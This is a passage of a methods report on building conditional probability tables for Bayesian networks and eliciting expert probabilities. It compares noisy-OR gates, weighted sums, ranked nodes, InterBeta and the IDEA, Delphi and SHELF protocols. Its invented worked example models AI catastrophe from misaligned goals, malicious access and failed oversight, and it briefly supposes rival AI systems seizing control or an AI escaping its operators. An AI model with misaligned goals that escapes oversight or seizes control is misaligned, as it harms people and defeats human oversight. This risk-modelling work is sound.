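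Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, take a different approach. They argue that the usual assumption, under which every parent has its own independent mechanism, is too strong for most real systems. Their method sorts the parents into blocks. Parents in the same block may interact in any way, while the blocks act independently. ("Surjective" is the mathematical word for a mapping that may send several parents to one mechanism but leaves no mechanism without a parent.)

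Part of the work then becomes a conversation about logic, in which an expert explains which parents belong together and what has to be true of a block for it to have an effect. In an example from Drury and colleagues, honey bees forage less if either rainfall or wind speed is high, so the two form a block joined by an OR. The modeller can then put probabilities in the step from parents to blocks, the step from blocks to the child, or both. Drury and colleagues recommend starting with probabilities only in the step from blocks to the child, because a block often corresponds to no real event and an expert will find it hard to say how likely it is. In one version, a surjective noisy-OR gate, six parents in three blocks need three numbers instead of six.

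Each parent can belong to only one block, but G interacts with both M and U. With M and G in one block and U in another, the total is 3.0%, because the method still treats U and G as independent. If all three share a block, the expert has to fill in the full table.

The alternative is to combine M and U with an OR into one block, "some danger is present", and ask the expert about that block together with G. This takes four numbers. If the expert judges the averages perfectly, the total risk is exactly 4.05%, but the model no longer distinguishes the two dangers. Given a catastrophe, it puts the probability of misaligned goals at 45%, while the full table gives 71%. This error matters if the model is used to compare sources of risk rather than only to estimate the total.

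| Method, applied to the invented example | Numbers needed | M and G | U and G | M, U and G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 8 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.380 | 4.05% |
| One noisy-OR gate | 4 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.030 | 0.79% |
| M and U merged into one danger | 4 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 4.05% |
| One gate, with a share stopped by oversight | 4 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.369 | 3.93% |
| M and G in one block, U in another | 5 | 0.300 | 0.011 | 0.306 | 3.01% |
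| One gate for each state of G | 6 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.369 | 4.02% |
| Recursive noisy-OR with all pairs | 7 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.370 | 4.03% |

None of these rules is designed for causes that offset each other. Drury and colleagues list a separate rule for this, the intercausal cancellation model, alongside the noisy-OR gate and its extensions, and note that it works only for yes-or-no events. The most extreme form of cancellation is an exclusive OR, in which the effect occurs if exactly one of two causes succeeds. Suppose two rival AI systems would each seize control with probability 0.3 without the other, and each would foil the other if both made a successful attempt. The exclusive OR gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while a noisy-OR gate gives 0.51. At 0.9 each, the two rules give 0.18 and 0.99. Both rules use the same expert estimates for single causes, so the choice between them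 depends entirely on what the expert thinks happens when both causes succeed.

### How often the gate fits real tables

Henrion's comparison in the apple-tree network is the most direct evidence, because the same expert's answers filled the tables both ways. The gaps between the two versions reached 0.15 in one table, but the expert generally chose from thirteen rounded values, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, so some of the gaps are no larger than the rounding. The smallest value above zero on that scale was 0.01, so an expert using it would have had to round half the single-cause answers in the invented example. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether a gate gets rare events right. Henrion thought it more reasonable to judge errors by odds than by plain differences. By that measure, 0.021 in place of 0.30 is wrong by a factor of 20.

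Zagorecki and Druzdzel (2013), in *Knowledge Engineering for Bayesian Networks*, looked at a wider range of tables. They wrote an algorithm that finds the noisy-MAX gate closest to an existing table and ran it on three networks built for practical use, Alarm (patient monitoring), Hailfinder (hail forecasting) and Hepar II (liver disease diagnosis). The gate fitted well for as many as 50% of the tables in two of the three networks. (The summary by Li and colleagues implies that this holds for all three.) The result covered both expert-supplied tables and tables learned from data. According to *Generalizations of the noisy-or model* (2015), the builders had not used noisy gates for these tables, so the good fit did not come from how they filled in the tables.

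The noisy-OR gate fits up to half the tables, so it is worth trying, but also worth checking each time.

In their review, Drury and colleagues found that interaction between parents mattered even in an ordinary medical table, the 24-row table for anxiety in a heart-disease network. They fitted each method to this table as closely as they could. A general model with independent mechanisms, the family that includes the noisy-OR gate, needed 9 numbers and missed the true probabilities by an average of 0.023 per row. Sorting the parents into blocks needed 14 numbers and missed by 0.015, while merging two parents through a logical rule needed only 8 and missed by 0.021. In both of these better models, the best rule behaved like an AND. The merging method, for example, joined high blood pressure with more than nine hours of sleep.

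These scores are best cases because the search already had the right answers, so experts would do worse with any of the methods. An average error of 0.02 is also large for a rare event, and all eight answers about a catastrophe could be below 0.02.

### From diagnosis to AI risk

The evidence on how well noisy-OR gates fit comes mostly from medicine, where causes often do act independently. Pneumonia and asthma can each produce a cough, and the chance that one does so rarely depends on whether the other is present. A catastrophe is different because people have built safeguards against it. Where the safeguards work, no single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the remaining routes tend to require both a danger and a failed defence. The table for the catastrophe itself is therefore the least likely to fit a noisy-OR gate. Tables further up the diagram, such as the one for access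 by a malicious group, may fit as well as medical tables.

A model could thus match the medical networks, with half its tables fitting well, and still be badly wrong about the total risk. Errors in one table of a diagnostic network may affect only a few symptoms, but almost every path in an AI risk model leads through the final table.

According to *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model*, the literature widely recommends the noisy-OR gate, but there is little evidence about how it affects a network's performance.

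A modeller can check whether a noisy-OR gate fits by asking for one more row of the table. After collecting the single-cause answers, the interviewer asks about the pair in which one cause is most likely to weaken a defence against the other. In the invented example, that pair is M and G. An answer of 0.30 where the gate gives 0.021 shows that the causes do not act independently. An answer of 0.025 would be weak evidence that they do, and the interviewer could then try a second pair.

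## What other methods fill a table from a few judgements?

If the extra question about M and G shows that two causes reinforce each other, a single noisy-OR gate is the wrong rule, and the modeller needs another way to fill the table. The modeller can redraw the diagram so that no event has many parents, or ask the expert for a few rows and interpolate the rest, which places each missing row between the rows the expert has judged. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, lists both among the main ways to obtain a table, alongside asking for every row directly, and notes that modellers can combine them.

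### Adding an event between the causes and the effect

Redrawing the diagram in this way is called parent divorcing. The modeller inserts a new event between some of the parents and the child, so that those parents no longer point to the child directly. In Asia, a small teaching network about chest disease, the event "tuberculosis or lung cancer" stands between the two diseases and the X-ray result, because an X-ray doesn't distinguish one disease from the other.

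A child with six yes-or-no parents needs a table of 64 rows. If three of those parents point to a new event instead, and that event points to the child, the new event needs 8 rows and the child, which now has four parents, needs 16, so the expert gives 24 numbers. Ten parents merged two at a time need nine tables of four rows each, or 36 numbers instead of 1,024. With three parents, merging two usually saves nothing, because the new event and the child then have four rows each, the same total of eight. It saves numbers only if logic fixes the new event's table, as it did when an OR merged M and U into one danger.

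The redrawn diagram makes a conditional independence assumption, that the grouped parents affect the child only through the new event. It can therefore no longer represent an interaction between one parent inside the group and one outside it, so Drury and colleagues advise grouping the parents that interact most.

The invented example breaks this condition because M is more dangerous than U when oversight fails. Merging them into one yes-or-no danger therefore understated the probability of misaligned goals after a catastrophe. Adding a third state corrects most of the error. The merged event can then be "no danger", "malicious access only" or "misaligned goals, with or without malicious access", and the table for C has 3 × 2 = 6 rows. If the expert judges these rows perfectly, the total and the probability of misaligned goals after a catastrophe both match the full table. The probability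 of malicious access is slightly off, at 49% instead of 52%.

Drury and colleagues also tried cruder changes on their 24-row table for anxiety. Removing depression, the parent they could drop with the least loss of accuracy, left 12 numbers, with an average error of 0.027 per row against the true probabilities. Merging all four parents into a single yes-or-no event left two numbers and raised the average error to 0.053. They suggest checking first whether any parent is weak enough to drop, which experts find fairly easy to judge, and then looking for parents to merge.

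### Das's weighted sum

Das's *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* starts from the problem that some rows are nearly impossible to imagine. In its example, a company's efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and the skill of its managers, each with five levels. An expert can hardly name a company with untrained staff, incompetent managers and very high morale, so a probability for that row would be close to a guess.

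Das's method avoids such rows in four steps:

1. For each state of each parent, the expert says which states of the other parents are most likely to go with it. Das calls the result a compatible row.
2. The expert gives the child's probabilities for each compatible row.
3. The expert gives each parent a weight for its influence on the child, and the weights add up to one.
4. A weighted average supplies every row of the table:

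P(effect in this row) = w₁ × P(effect in the compatible row for parent 1's state) + w₂ × P(effect in the compatible row for parent 2's state) + …

The number of rows to judge is the total number of parent states, which for the company is 15 instead of 125. If the states match one to one, so that very low goes with very low, low with low, and so on, the expert judges only five rows, however many parents there are. Yes-or-no parents that match in this way need two rows, one with every parent true and one with every parent false.

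With weights of 0.4 for M, 0.2 for U and 0.4 for G, the invented example needs two rows, 0.38 and 0.001. When M and G are true and U is false, the weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.38 ≈ 0.304.

| Parents that are true | Weighted sum | Invented table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| M | 0.153 | 0.02 |
| U | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| G | 0.153 | 0.002 |
| M and U | 0.228 | 0.03 |
| M and G | 0.304 | 0.30 |
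| U and G | 0.228 | 0.10 |
| M, U and G | 0.380 | 0.38 |

The total is 11.5%, nearly three times the correct 4.05%, whereas the single noisy-OR gate gave 0.79%. The row for M and G is almost exactly right. The worst error is in the row for G alone, where oversight fails but there is nothing dangerous to oversee. The probability in that row is 76 times too high, and the row adds 3.4 percentage points to the total.

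### Why averaging overstates a risk that needs several conditions

In a weighted average, each parent that is true adds its share of the probability regardless of the other parents' states. M adds 0.4 of the difference between the probabilities in the two judged rows even when oversight holds. But if a catastrophe needs both a danger and a failed defence, either one alone should add almost nothing.

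Better weights would not solve this. In the invented example, the total always equals 0.001 + 0.379 × (0.2 × M's weight + 0.3 × U's weight + 0.4 × G's weight). The lowest possible total is 7.7%, when M has all the weight.

The formula for the total also has no term for how often the causes occur together. If weak oversight made it much easier for a malicious group to get access, G and U would coincide more often. The true risk would rise, since the probability in the row for both is ten times that in the row for U alone, but the weighted sum would stay the same. For risks that depend on several failures happening at once, this is a more serious fault than the overstatement, because the model would show no benefit from making the failures independent.

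The choice of compatible rows can reverse the error. Das defines a compatible state as the one most likely to accompany the state in question. M, U and G are each more likely to be false than true, so the compatible row for "M is true" is the one with M alone, at 0.02. The expert would then judge the same four rows as for a noisy-OR gate, and no average of those answers can exceed 0.02. The total falls to 0.32%. The method also calculates 0.0086 for the row with M alone, although the expert put it at 0.02. A modeller using Das's method for rare events would have to define the compatible rows by hand.

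Das did not test the method against known tables, arguing that such tables seldom exist. Das defends it by arguing that experts judge an unfamiliar case by starting from familiar ones and adjusting, and uses the geometry of probability distributions to show that a weighted average does the same. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Elicitation Techniques for Bayesian Network Models* likewise suggests that rules of this kind can formalise an expert's informal reasoning. This defence is weak if the informal reasoning is wrong, and Das concedes that such shortcuts can lead to systematic errors.

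Hassall's algorithm doesn't use the two judged rows. For yes-or-no events, the probability is the combined weight of the parents that are true divided by the combined weight of all the parents, so it runs from 0 to 1. In the invented example, this would make the total 30%. Drury and colleagues prove that the rule is equivalent to a model in which every parent acts through its own independent mechanism. G violates that assumption.

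### Ranked nodes

Fenton, Neil and Caballero published the ranked nodes method in 2007 for events whose states have an order, such as low, medium and high. The modeller divides a scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each state, so that three states cover a third of the scale each. A parent's state then corresponds to a position x on the scale, and a formula combines the parents' positions into a centre for the child:

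centre = (w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The software draws a bell curve around this centre, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and takes the area under the curve over each interval as the probability of the corresponding state. It repeats the calculation for many points inside the parents' intervals and averages the results.

The expert supplies one weight for each parent and one number for the width of the bell curve, so ten parents need 11 numbers. The modeller also chooses the formula for the centre, and this choice decides how the causes interact. A weighted minimum can replace the weighted mean. For each parent in turn, it calculates

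(wᵢ × xᵢ + the sum of the other positions) ÷ (wᵢ + n − 1)

and takes the lowest result. Three parents at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a plain mean of 0.63. The weighted minimum, with a weight of 5 for each, is 0.33. One missing condition then holds the child down, as it should when every condition is necessary. A weighted maximum does the reverse, and suits causes that are each sufficient.

Experts usually find the weights and the width by trial and error. In *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025) regard this as one of the method's main flaws. They tested a version in which the expert judges 2(n + 1) rows and software finds the settings that best fit them. These rows are the two ends of the table and the rows in which one parent differs from all the others.

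Ranked nodes are awkward for rare events. With a yes-or-no child and the weighted mean, the curves for the all-false and all-true rows are mirror images, so the probabilities in those rows must add up to one. The invented example has 0.001 and 0.38 there, which no weights or curve width can produce. The method fits a variable such as quality of oversight (low, medium or high) much better than the catastrophe itself.

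### Cain's calculator and EBBN

Cain's calculator comes from a 2001 guide to planning in natural resource management. The expert judges the highest row, the lowest row and every row in which just one parent is missing. For yes-or-no parents that makes n + 2 rows, or 12 for ten parents. Each parent then gets a factor that measures how much of the effect survives without it:

factor = (row with only this parent missing − lowest row) ÷ (highest row − lowest row)

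P(effect) = lowest row + (highest row − lowest row) × the factors of all the missing parents

In the invented example, the three extra rows have probabilities of 0.10 without M, 0.30 without U and 0.03 without G, which gives factors of 0.26, 0.79 and 0.08. With M alone, U and G are missing, so the probability is 0.001 + 0.379 × 0.79 × 0.08, or about 0.024, close to the table's 0.02. The total is 5.8%. Multiplying the factors works much better than averaging here, because the low factor for G reduces every row in which oversight holds.

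Nearly all the remaining error is in the row for G alone, where the calculator gives 0.079 and the table has 0.002. Removing either U or M lowers the probability of catastrophe only a little, because the other can still cause one, but removing both leaves no danger. The calculator misses this and multiplies the two separate reductions, because none of the rows the expert judged has both dangers absent while oversight fails.

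*Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* presents a related method, EBBN. It also needs events with ordered states, and the number of probabilities the expert must judge grows only linearly. EBBN fills in the other values by piecewise linear interpolation, which joins known points with straight lines. If the child is a yes-or-no event and the expert has judged only the two end rows, the interpolation is a single straight line, and the weights used above would again give 11.5%.

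### InterBeta

InterBeta, which Mascaro and Woodberry published in 2022, interpolates between curves instead of between probabilities. It places the child's states on a scale from 0 to 1, as ranked nodes do, but describes each row by a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expert gives the lowest row and the highest row, and software fits a curve to each. Every other row then gets a weight W between 0 and 1, usually the weighted average of its parents' positions, and the software calculates

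α = W × α of the highest row + (1 − W) × α of the lowest row

and does the same for β. It cuts the resulting curve into equal intervals, one for each state of the child, and the areas are the probabilities.

For a child with s states, the two end rows take 2s numbers, counting the last entry of each row. The modeller can treat all parents as equally important, ask for one weight per parent, or ask for a weight for every state of every parent. An expert can also give a weight for each row, but then the number of judgements again grows as fast as the table.

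When the child is yes-or-no, each judged row gives one probability, but the curve has two unknowns, so many curves fit equally well. Suppose a catastrophe corresponds to the upper half of the scale. In the invented example, setting α to 1 and fitting β gives a total of 2.4%, while setting β to 1 and fitting α gives 12.7%. Both versions match the expert's two rows exactly and use the same weights.

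The result also depends on how W is calculated. If W is a geometric mean, it is zero whenever any parent is in its lowest state, so all those rows become copies of the lowest row. Blomaard and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and propose a corrected version, but copying the lowest row is correct for an effect that needs every condition. In the invented example, U is not needed, so the geometric mean gives a total that is too low, 1.0%.

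Blomaard and colleagues also propose a variant called ExtraBeta, in which the expert chooses two rows to judge, one from the upper half of the table and one from the lower half. Software then extends the pattern in both directions. This could help with AI catastrophe, because an expert may find it easier to picture a misaligned system under failing oversight than all the dangers at once. In tests on tables about honey bees, results were generally better when the two chosen rows were further apart.

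The next table compares these methods on the invented example. Methods that need weights use 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Method | Judgements needed | M and G | G alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 8 rows | 0.300 | 0.002 | 4.05% |
| New event with three states | 6 rows | 0.324 | 0.002 | 4.05% |
| Weighted sum, all-true and all-false rows | 2 rows, 3 weights | 0.304 | 0.153 | 11.5% |
| Weighted sum, most likely companions | 4 rows, 3 weights | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.32% |
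| Cain's calculator | 5 rows | 0.300 | 0.079 | 5.8% |
| InterBeta, α set to 1 | 2 rows, 3 weights | 0.116 | 0.011 | 2.4% |
| InterBeta, β set to 1 | 2 rows, 3 weights | 0.318 | 0.175 | 12.7% |

### How the methods compare in published tests

Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, evaluated five methods for human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people such as control-room operators are to make a mistake under given conditions. The methods were EBBN, Cain's calculator, ranked nodes, a method by Røed and colleagues, and functional interpolation. They used two simple examples to assess whether each method could represent strong influences, interactions between factors and different degrees of uncertainty, and how many questions it would need in a larger network.

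According to the summary by Blomaard and colleagues, EBBN, Cain's calculator and Røed's method had difficulty representing interactions among several factors, while functional interpolation had the least difficulty.

Functional interpolation does better because the expert judges more combinations. The expert assesses a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst states, which is 2ⁿ rows for n parents, and the software interpolates only the rows in between. With three four-state parents, the expert assesses 8 rows instead of 64. Yes-or-no parents have no states in between, so the expert fills in the entire table. The method would therefore get the invented example exactly right but save the expert no work. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang had themselves proposed functional interpolation a year earlier, so their finding needed an outside check.

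Blomaard and colleagues compared InterBeta, ranked nodes and functional interpolation by a different standard, how well each could rebuild tables that experts had filled in completely. They collected 34 such tables, on honey bees in Britain, household food security in Australia and the survival of polar bears. The results below are for the largest, a table about sea ice with 72 rows and 288 entries. Mean divergence measures how far the rebuilt rows are from the originals, with zero for a perfect match. Agreement is the share of rows in which the rebuilt and original tables have the same most likely state.

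| Method | Numbers from the expert | Mean divergence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, two end rows | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, with parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, with a weight for every row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Functional interpolation (beta curve) | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |

They recommend InterBeta with parent weights as the best compromise. Asking for an extra row in the middle of the table worsened the fit here, raising the divergence from 0.13 to 0.65.

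Like the scores for the anxiety table, these are best cases, because software fitted each method to the finished table. Experts might fall short of these scores by different amounts for different methods. Neither measure is much use for a catastrophe table. In all eight rows of the invented example, "no catastrophe" is the most likely state, so the weighted sum that triples the risk would score 100% agreement. The mean divergence gives every row the same weight, whether the row is common or almost impossible.

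Drury and colleagues conclude in their review that no method is best everywhere and modellers should choose one separately for each event in a network. They recommend combining approaches, for example by merging parents that interact and then interpolating over the resulting smaller table. They also plan to test these shortcuts directly by building the same network twice, once with full elicitation and once with the shortcuts.

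When a table has a few recorded cases, as with cyberattacks, experts can help without giving any probabilities. Rohmer cites experiments on twelve public networks in which knowing only the direction of each influence (for instance, that a cause never lowers the probability of the effect) improved tables learned from small samples. The tables still improved when some of the directions were wrong. Rohmer found no study that compared all the methods of this kind.

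The table below matches the main kinds of interaction to the methods that suit them.

| How the causes combine | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each cause can produce the effect alone, through its own mechanism | Noisy-OR, or noisy-MAX if the effect has degrees | Hidden synergy makes the result too low |
| Each factor shifts the effect by a share, and none is essential | Weighted sum, ranked nodes with a mean, or InterBeta with parent weights | Too high if any factor turns out to be essential |
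| Every condition is needed | Noisy-AND, Cain's calculator, or ranked nodes with a weighted minimum | Too low in rows where another route to the effect exists |
| One condition, such as failed oversight, changes the strength of all the others | A separate gate for each state of that condition | The number of gates doubles with each such condition |
| Several causes matter only through one shared event | Parent divorcing | The model loses differences between the grouped causes |
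| A few known pairs reinforce each other | Recursive noisy-OR | Impossible values if a cause lowers the risk |
| Causes offset each other, or nobody knows how they combine | Full table, or functional interpolation if parents have three or more states | The number of questions grows exponentially |

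## How should experts be asked for conditional probabilities?

Every method of filling a table starts from an expert's answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if oversight has failed. People misread these questions in several ways, and one misread question can distort the total as badly as an unsuitable gate.

### Mixing up the condition and the event

In the invented example, the probability of a catastrophe given that oversight has failed is 9.0%. The probability that oversight had failed, given that a catastrophe has happened, is 89%. An expert who gives the second number when the interviewer wanted the first is too high by a factor of ten. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

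P(G given C) ÷ P(C given G) = P(G) ÷ P(C) = 0.4 ÷ 0.0405 ≈ 9.9

The two probabilities are close only when the cause and the effect are about equally common, so confusing them does the most harm when the effect is rare.

Evidence often gives experts the probability of a cause given its effect, when the model needs the probability of the effect given the cause. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2002), in *Probabilities for a probabilistic network*, searched the medical literature for a network on oesophageal cancer and found statements such as "70% of the patients with oesophageal cancer are smokers", but their network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. Accident investigators also work backwards from the harm. An expert who has read their reports knows how often oversight had failed before a disaster, but may know little about how often it failed without causing one.

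People also judge by resemblance. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a man called Dick came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The description of Dick fitted both professions equally well, so the right probability that he was an engineer was 30%. The median answer was 50%. Failed oversight fits a story about catastrophe well, and an expert who judges by that fit will give a high probability of catastrophe given failed oversight, without allowing for how rare catastrophes are.

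### Conditions that nobody has seen

A row of the table may describe a situation that has never arisen. Van der Gaag and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they questioned two specialists in gastrointestinal cancer. They first wrote their questions in mathematical notation, but the experts kept confusing the event with the condition. Next they tried frequencies, asking the experts to imagine 100 patients with a certain kind of tumour and say how many could swallow only liquid food. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the experts could not picture 100 such patients.

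PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, recommends frequencies as the preferred way to express probabilities. Renooij notes that frequencies make it easier for people to notice when their answers add up to more than 100. But the expert needs a population to count. If an interviewer asks about 100 worlds in which oversight has failed, the expert has no observed cases to draw on.

Short descriptions worked better with the cancer specialists. Each one stated the patient's condition and then asked how likely the event was. A question for the row in which M and G are true could follow the same pattern:

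*Consider a world in which a highly capable AI system has misaligned goals and oversight has failed. No malicious group has uncontrolled access to such a system. How likely is an AI catastrophe by the given date?*

Putting the condition in the statements and the event in the question makes them harder to swap. The description must also say which parent is false. Otherwise the expert may average over that parent being true or false, the mistake that made the answer for M alone seven times too high.

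The description given to experts should be complete but plain. People who cannot recall any cases of an event tend to judge its likelihood by how easily they can imagine it. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call this availability bias in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a report on medical decisions. A vivid account of how an AI system escapes its operators could therefore raise experts' estimates without adding any evidence.

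### Learning that oversight has failed, and supposing that it fails

An expert can treat a condition as news or as a hypothetical change. If you *learn* that oversight has failed, you also learn something about why it failed, and the reason may make a catastrophe more likely in other ways. If you *suppose* that someone shuts oversight down and changes nothing else, you learn nothing about the causes of failure. In his later work on causation, Pearl writes the second kind of condition with a "do", as in P(catastrophe | do(oversight fails)).

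In the original example nothing causes G, so both readings give 9.0%. Now suppose there is a 0.5 probability that developers are racing to release their systems. During a race, oversight fails with probability 0.7 and a system has misaligned goals with probability 0.35. Without a race, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. These numbers are also invented. They keep the overall probabilities of G and M at 0.4 and 0.2, and the table for C is unchanged.

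| What the expert takes the question to mean | Probability of a race | Probability of M | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is known about oversight | 50% | 20% | 5.3% |
| We learn that oversight has failed | 87.5% | 31% | 12.3% |
| Someone shuts oversight down, and nothing else changes | 50% | 20% | 9.0% |

Most failures of oversight happen during a race, so news of a failure raises the probability of a race to 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 0.875. The probability of misaligned goals then becomes 0.875 × 0.35 + 0.125 × 0.05, or about 0.31. Shutting oversight down by hand is no evidence of a race, and M stays at 0.2. (The first row is above the 4.05% of the original example because M and G now tend to occur together.)

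An expert asked for the probability of a catastrophe "given that oversight fails" could either treat the failure as news or suppose it, and the interviewer can't tell from the number which one the expert did. Asking "If it turns out that oversight has failed, how likely is a catastrophe?" encourages the first reading. Asking "If someone were to shut down all oversight and change nothing else, how likely would a catastrophe be?" encourages the second.

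The right wording depends on how the answer will be used. A forecaster updating after a reported oversight failure needs the probability after learning, while a policymaker deciding whether to fund better oversight needs the probability under supposition, because better oversight would not end the race. In this example, learning that oversight has failed rather than held changes the probability of C by 11.7 percentage points, but changing the state of oversight changes it by 8.2 points. A policymaker who used the 11.7-point difference would overstate the benefit of better oversight by about 40%.

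A question that fixes every parent is safer. Once the row specifies whether M is true, learning about G cannot change the expert's belief about M, so the answer is the same whether the expert learns the parents' states or someone sets them. The answers differ only if the race also leads to catastrophe by a route missing from the diagram. Suppose such a route makes the probability in the row where only G is true 0.003 during a race and 0.001 otherwise. The answer is then 0.002 if someone sets all three parents to those states, and about 0.0027 if the expert learns them. If an expert answers the two wordings differently for a complete row, they probably have a missing cause in mind, which the modeller can add.

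Shared causes are easy to leave out. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between event probabilities.

### How two cancer specialists gave 900 probabilities

The oesophageal cancer network shows how much careful wording can speed up elicitation. Van der Gaag and colleagues had spent over a year, on and off, trying standard methods without success. In one, the specialists marked their answers on a line labelled only 0, 50 and 100, which they said gave them "very little to go by". When they marked several answers on one line, they tended to space the marks evenly because it looked neat. In another, they chose between a lottery with known odds and one that pays out if the patient has a certain condition, and the interviewer varied the odds until they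 had no preference. The specialists found these bets hard to imagine and sometimes unethical.

In the new method, the researchers printed each question beside a vertical scale with words on one side and numbers on the other. The anchors were "(almost) certain" (100), "probable" (85), "expected" (75), "fifty-fifty" (50), "uncertain" (25), "improbable" (15) and "(almost) impossible" (0). The researchers had derived these positions from studies in which people listed the expressions they used, ranked them and compared them in pairs. The specialists relied on the words when they felt unsure and used the numbers more as the interviews went on.

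The specialists saw all the questions for a table row on one sheet, or on sheets they could lay side by side. They started with the state they found easiest to judge and divided the remaining probability among the others. Grouping the questions this way saved them from repeatedly picturing a new patient and let them check that each row added up to 1.

The experts also began to describe one row by comparing it with another, for example saying that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10% worse off than patients with polypoid ones. The researchers turned this into a calculation that moves 10% of each stage's probability to the next worse stage. A row of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 would become 0.36, 0.31, 0.21 and 0.12. Such comparisons supplied 241 of the network's 900 probabilities.

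The network had 39 variables, and filling it took five interviews of about two hours each. The specialists gave 150 to 175 answers an hour while they were answering, but they averaged fewer than about 90 an hour over the full ten hours, because some of the 900 probabilities were calculated. The interviewers also spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing it, or 60 to 75 hours in all.

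Van der Gaag and colleagues then compared the answers with the records of 156 patients. They could estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities from the records, and 68% of the specialists' answers for these fell inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval. This is a modest result, because the intervals were wide, averaging 0.25, and nearly all accurate answers should fall inside them. The data supported nine of the 23 comparisons between rows that the researchers could check.

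The network as a whole did better. It was used to identify which of six stages a patient's cancer had reached, based on symptoms and test results. The stage it rated most likely matched the recorded stage for 51% of patients at first, and for 85% after the researchers corrected errors in the records and added three variables for missing tests. They found those faults by studying the same 156 patients, so the second figure is not an independent test. Checking only the most likely stage can also hide errors in the probabilities, since 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice.

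The scale would work badly for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It has no mark between "(almost) impossible" and "improbable", where six of the eight entries in the invented table lie. Also, 63% of the answers the experts gave directly were at the printed anchors, partly because so many were 0 or 100. Renooij suggests using odds for rare events. Most people can tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 1,000 more easily than 0.002 from 0.001.

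### The IDEA protocol step by step

The two cancer specialists agreed on every answer before marking it, so the numbers don't show where they disagreed or how unsure they were. The IDEA protocol keeps both kinds of information. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe five steps:

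1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a first answer.
3. Everyone sees how the answers compare. A facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of any different readings of the question.
4. Each expert privately gives a second answer.
5. An analyst combines the second answers by calculation.

In the second and fourth steps, the expert gives four answers about a quantity, in this order: its lowest plausible value, its highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the extremes first keeps the expert from fixing on a best guess and adjusting too little from it. According to Hemming and colleagues, this format reduces overconfidence.

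Experts choose different confidence levels for their ranges, so the analyst rescales each range to a common level, such as 80%. Suppose an expert gives the row for M and G a lowest value of 0.10, a best guess of 0.30 and a highest value of 0.50, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. Each end of the range is 0.20 from the best guess. Multiplying that distance by 80 ÷ 60 gives 0.27, so the 80% range runs from 0.03 to 0.57.

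This calculation can fail for rare events. If an expert gives the row for G alone a lowest value of 0.0005, a best guess of 0.002 and 50% confidence, the new lower limit is 0.002 − 0.0015 × 1.6 = −0.0004, but a probability can't be negative. An analyst can avoid this by stretching the range on a log-odds scale.

The confidence question is also hard to interpret when the answer is itself a probability. Researchers can count the turtles stranded on a coast and check whether the total fell inside the range, but they can't measure the probability of a one-off catastrophe. A shorter form of the protocol leaves the question out. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used this shorter form to ask for the probability that published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Murray, Barrett and colleagues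 (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have adopted IDEA for estimates of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

### How Delphi and SHELF differ

Delphi also has several rounds of private answers, but the experts never talk to each other and see only the summaries, which sometimes include written reasons. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, experts first answer separately, then meet and agree on one answer. If they can't agree, the facilitator asks how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. Soares and colleagues mention a study in which doctors used SHELF to estimate how long multiple myeloma patients would live beyond the end of a short trial.

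| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Written summaries only | Discussion between two private rounds | Discussion after one private round |
| Final number | Agreement after several rounds, or a calculation after a fixed number | Calculation from the second private answers | Agreement reached by the group |
| Main weakness | Experts can't question each other's reasons | Discussion takes time and a facilitator | Social pressure, and a range that may be too narrow |

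When evidence is scarce, Soares and colleagues favour protocols in which experts talk and reach consensus, because the experts can learn from one another. But when the purpose is to show how uncertain a quantity is, they warn that consensus may hide disagreement. Both conditions hold for AI catastrophe, so their advice conflicts. The IDEA protocol is a reasonable compromise, since experts can share what they know without having to agree. The most important fact about published guesses of AI extinction risk is how widely they differ, and a single agreed number would hide this.

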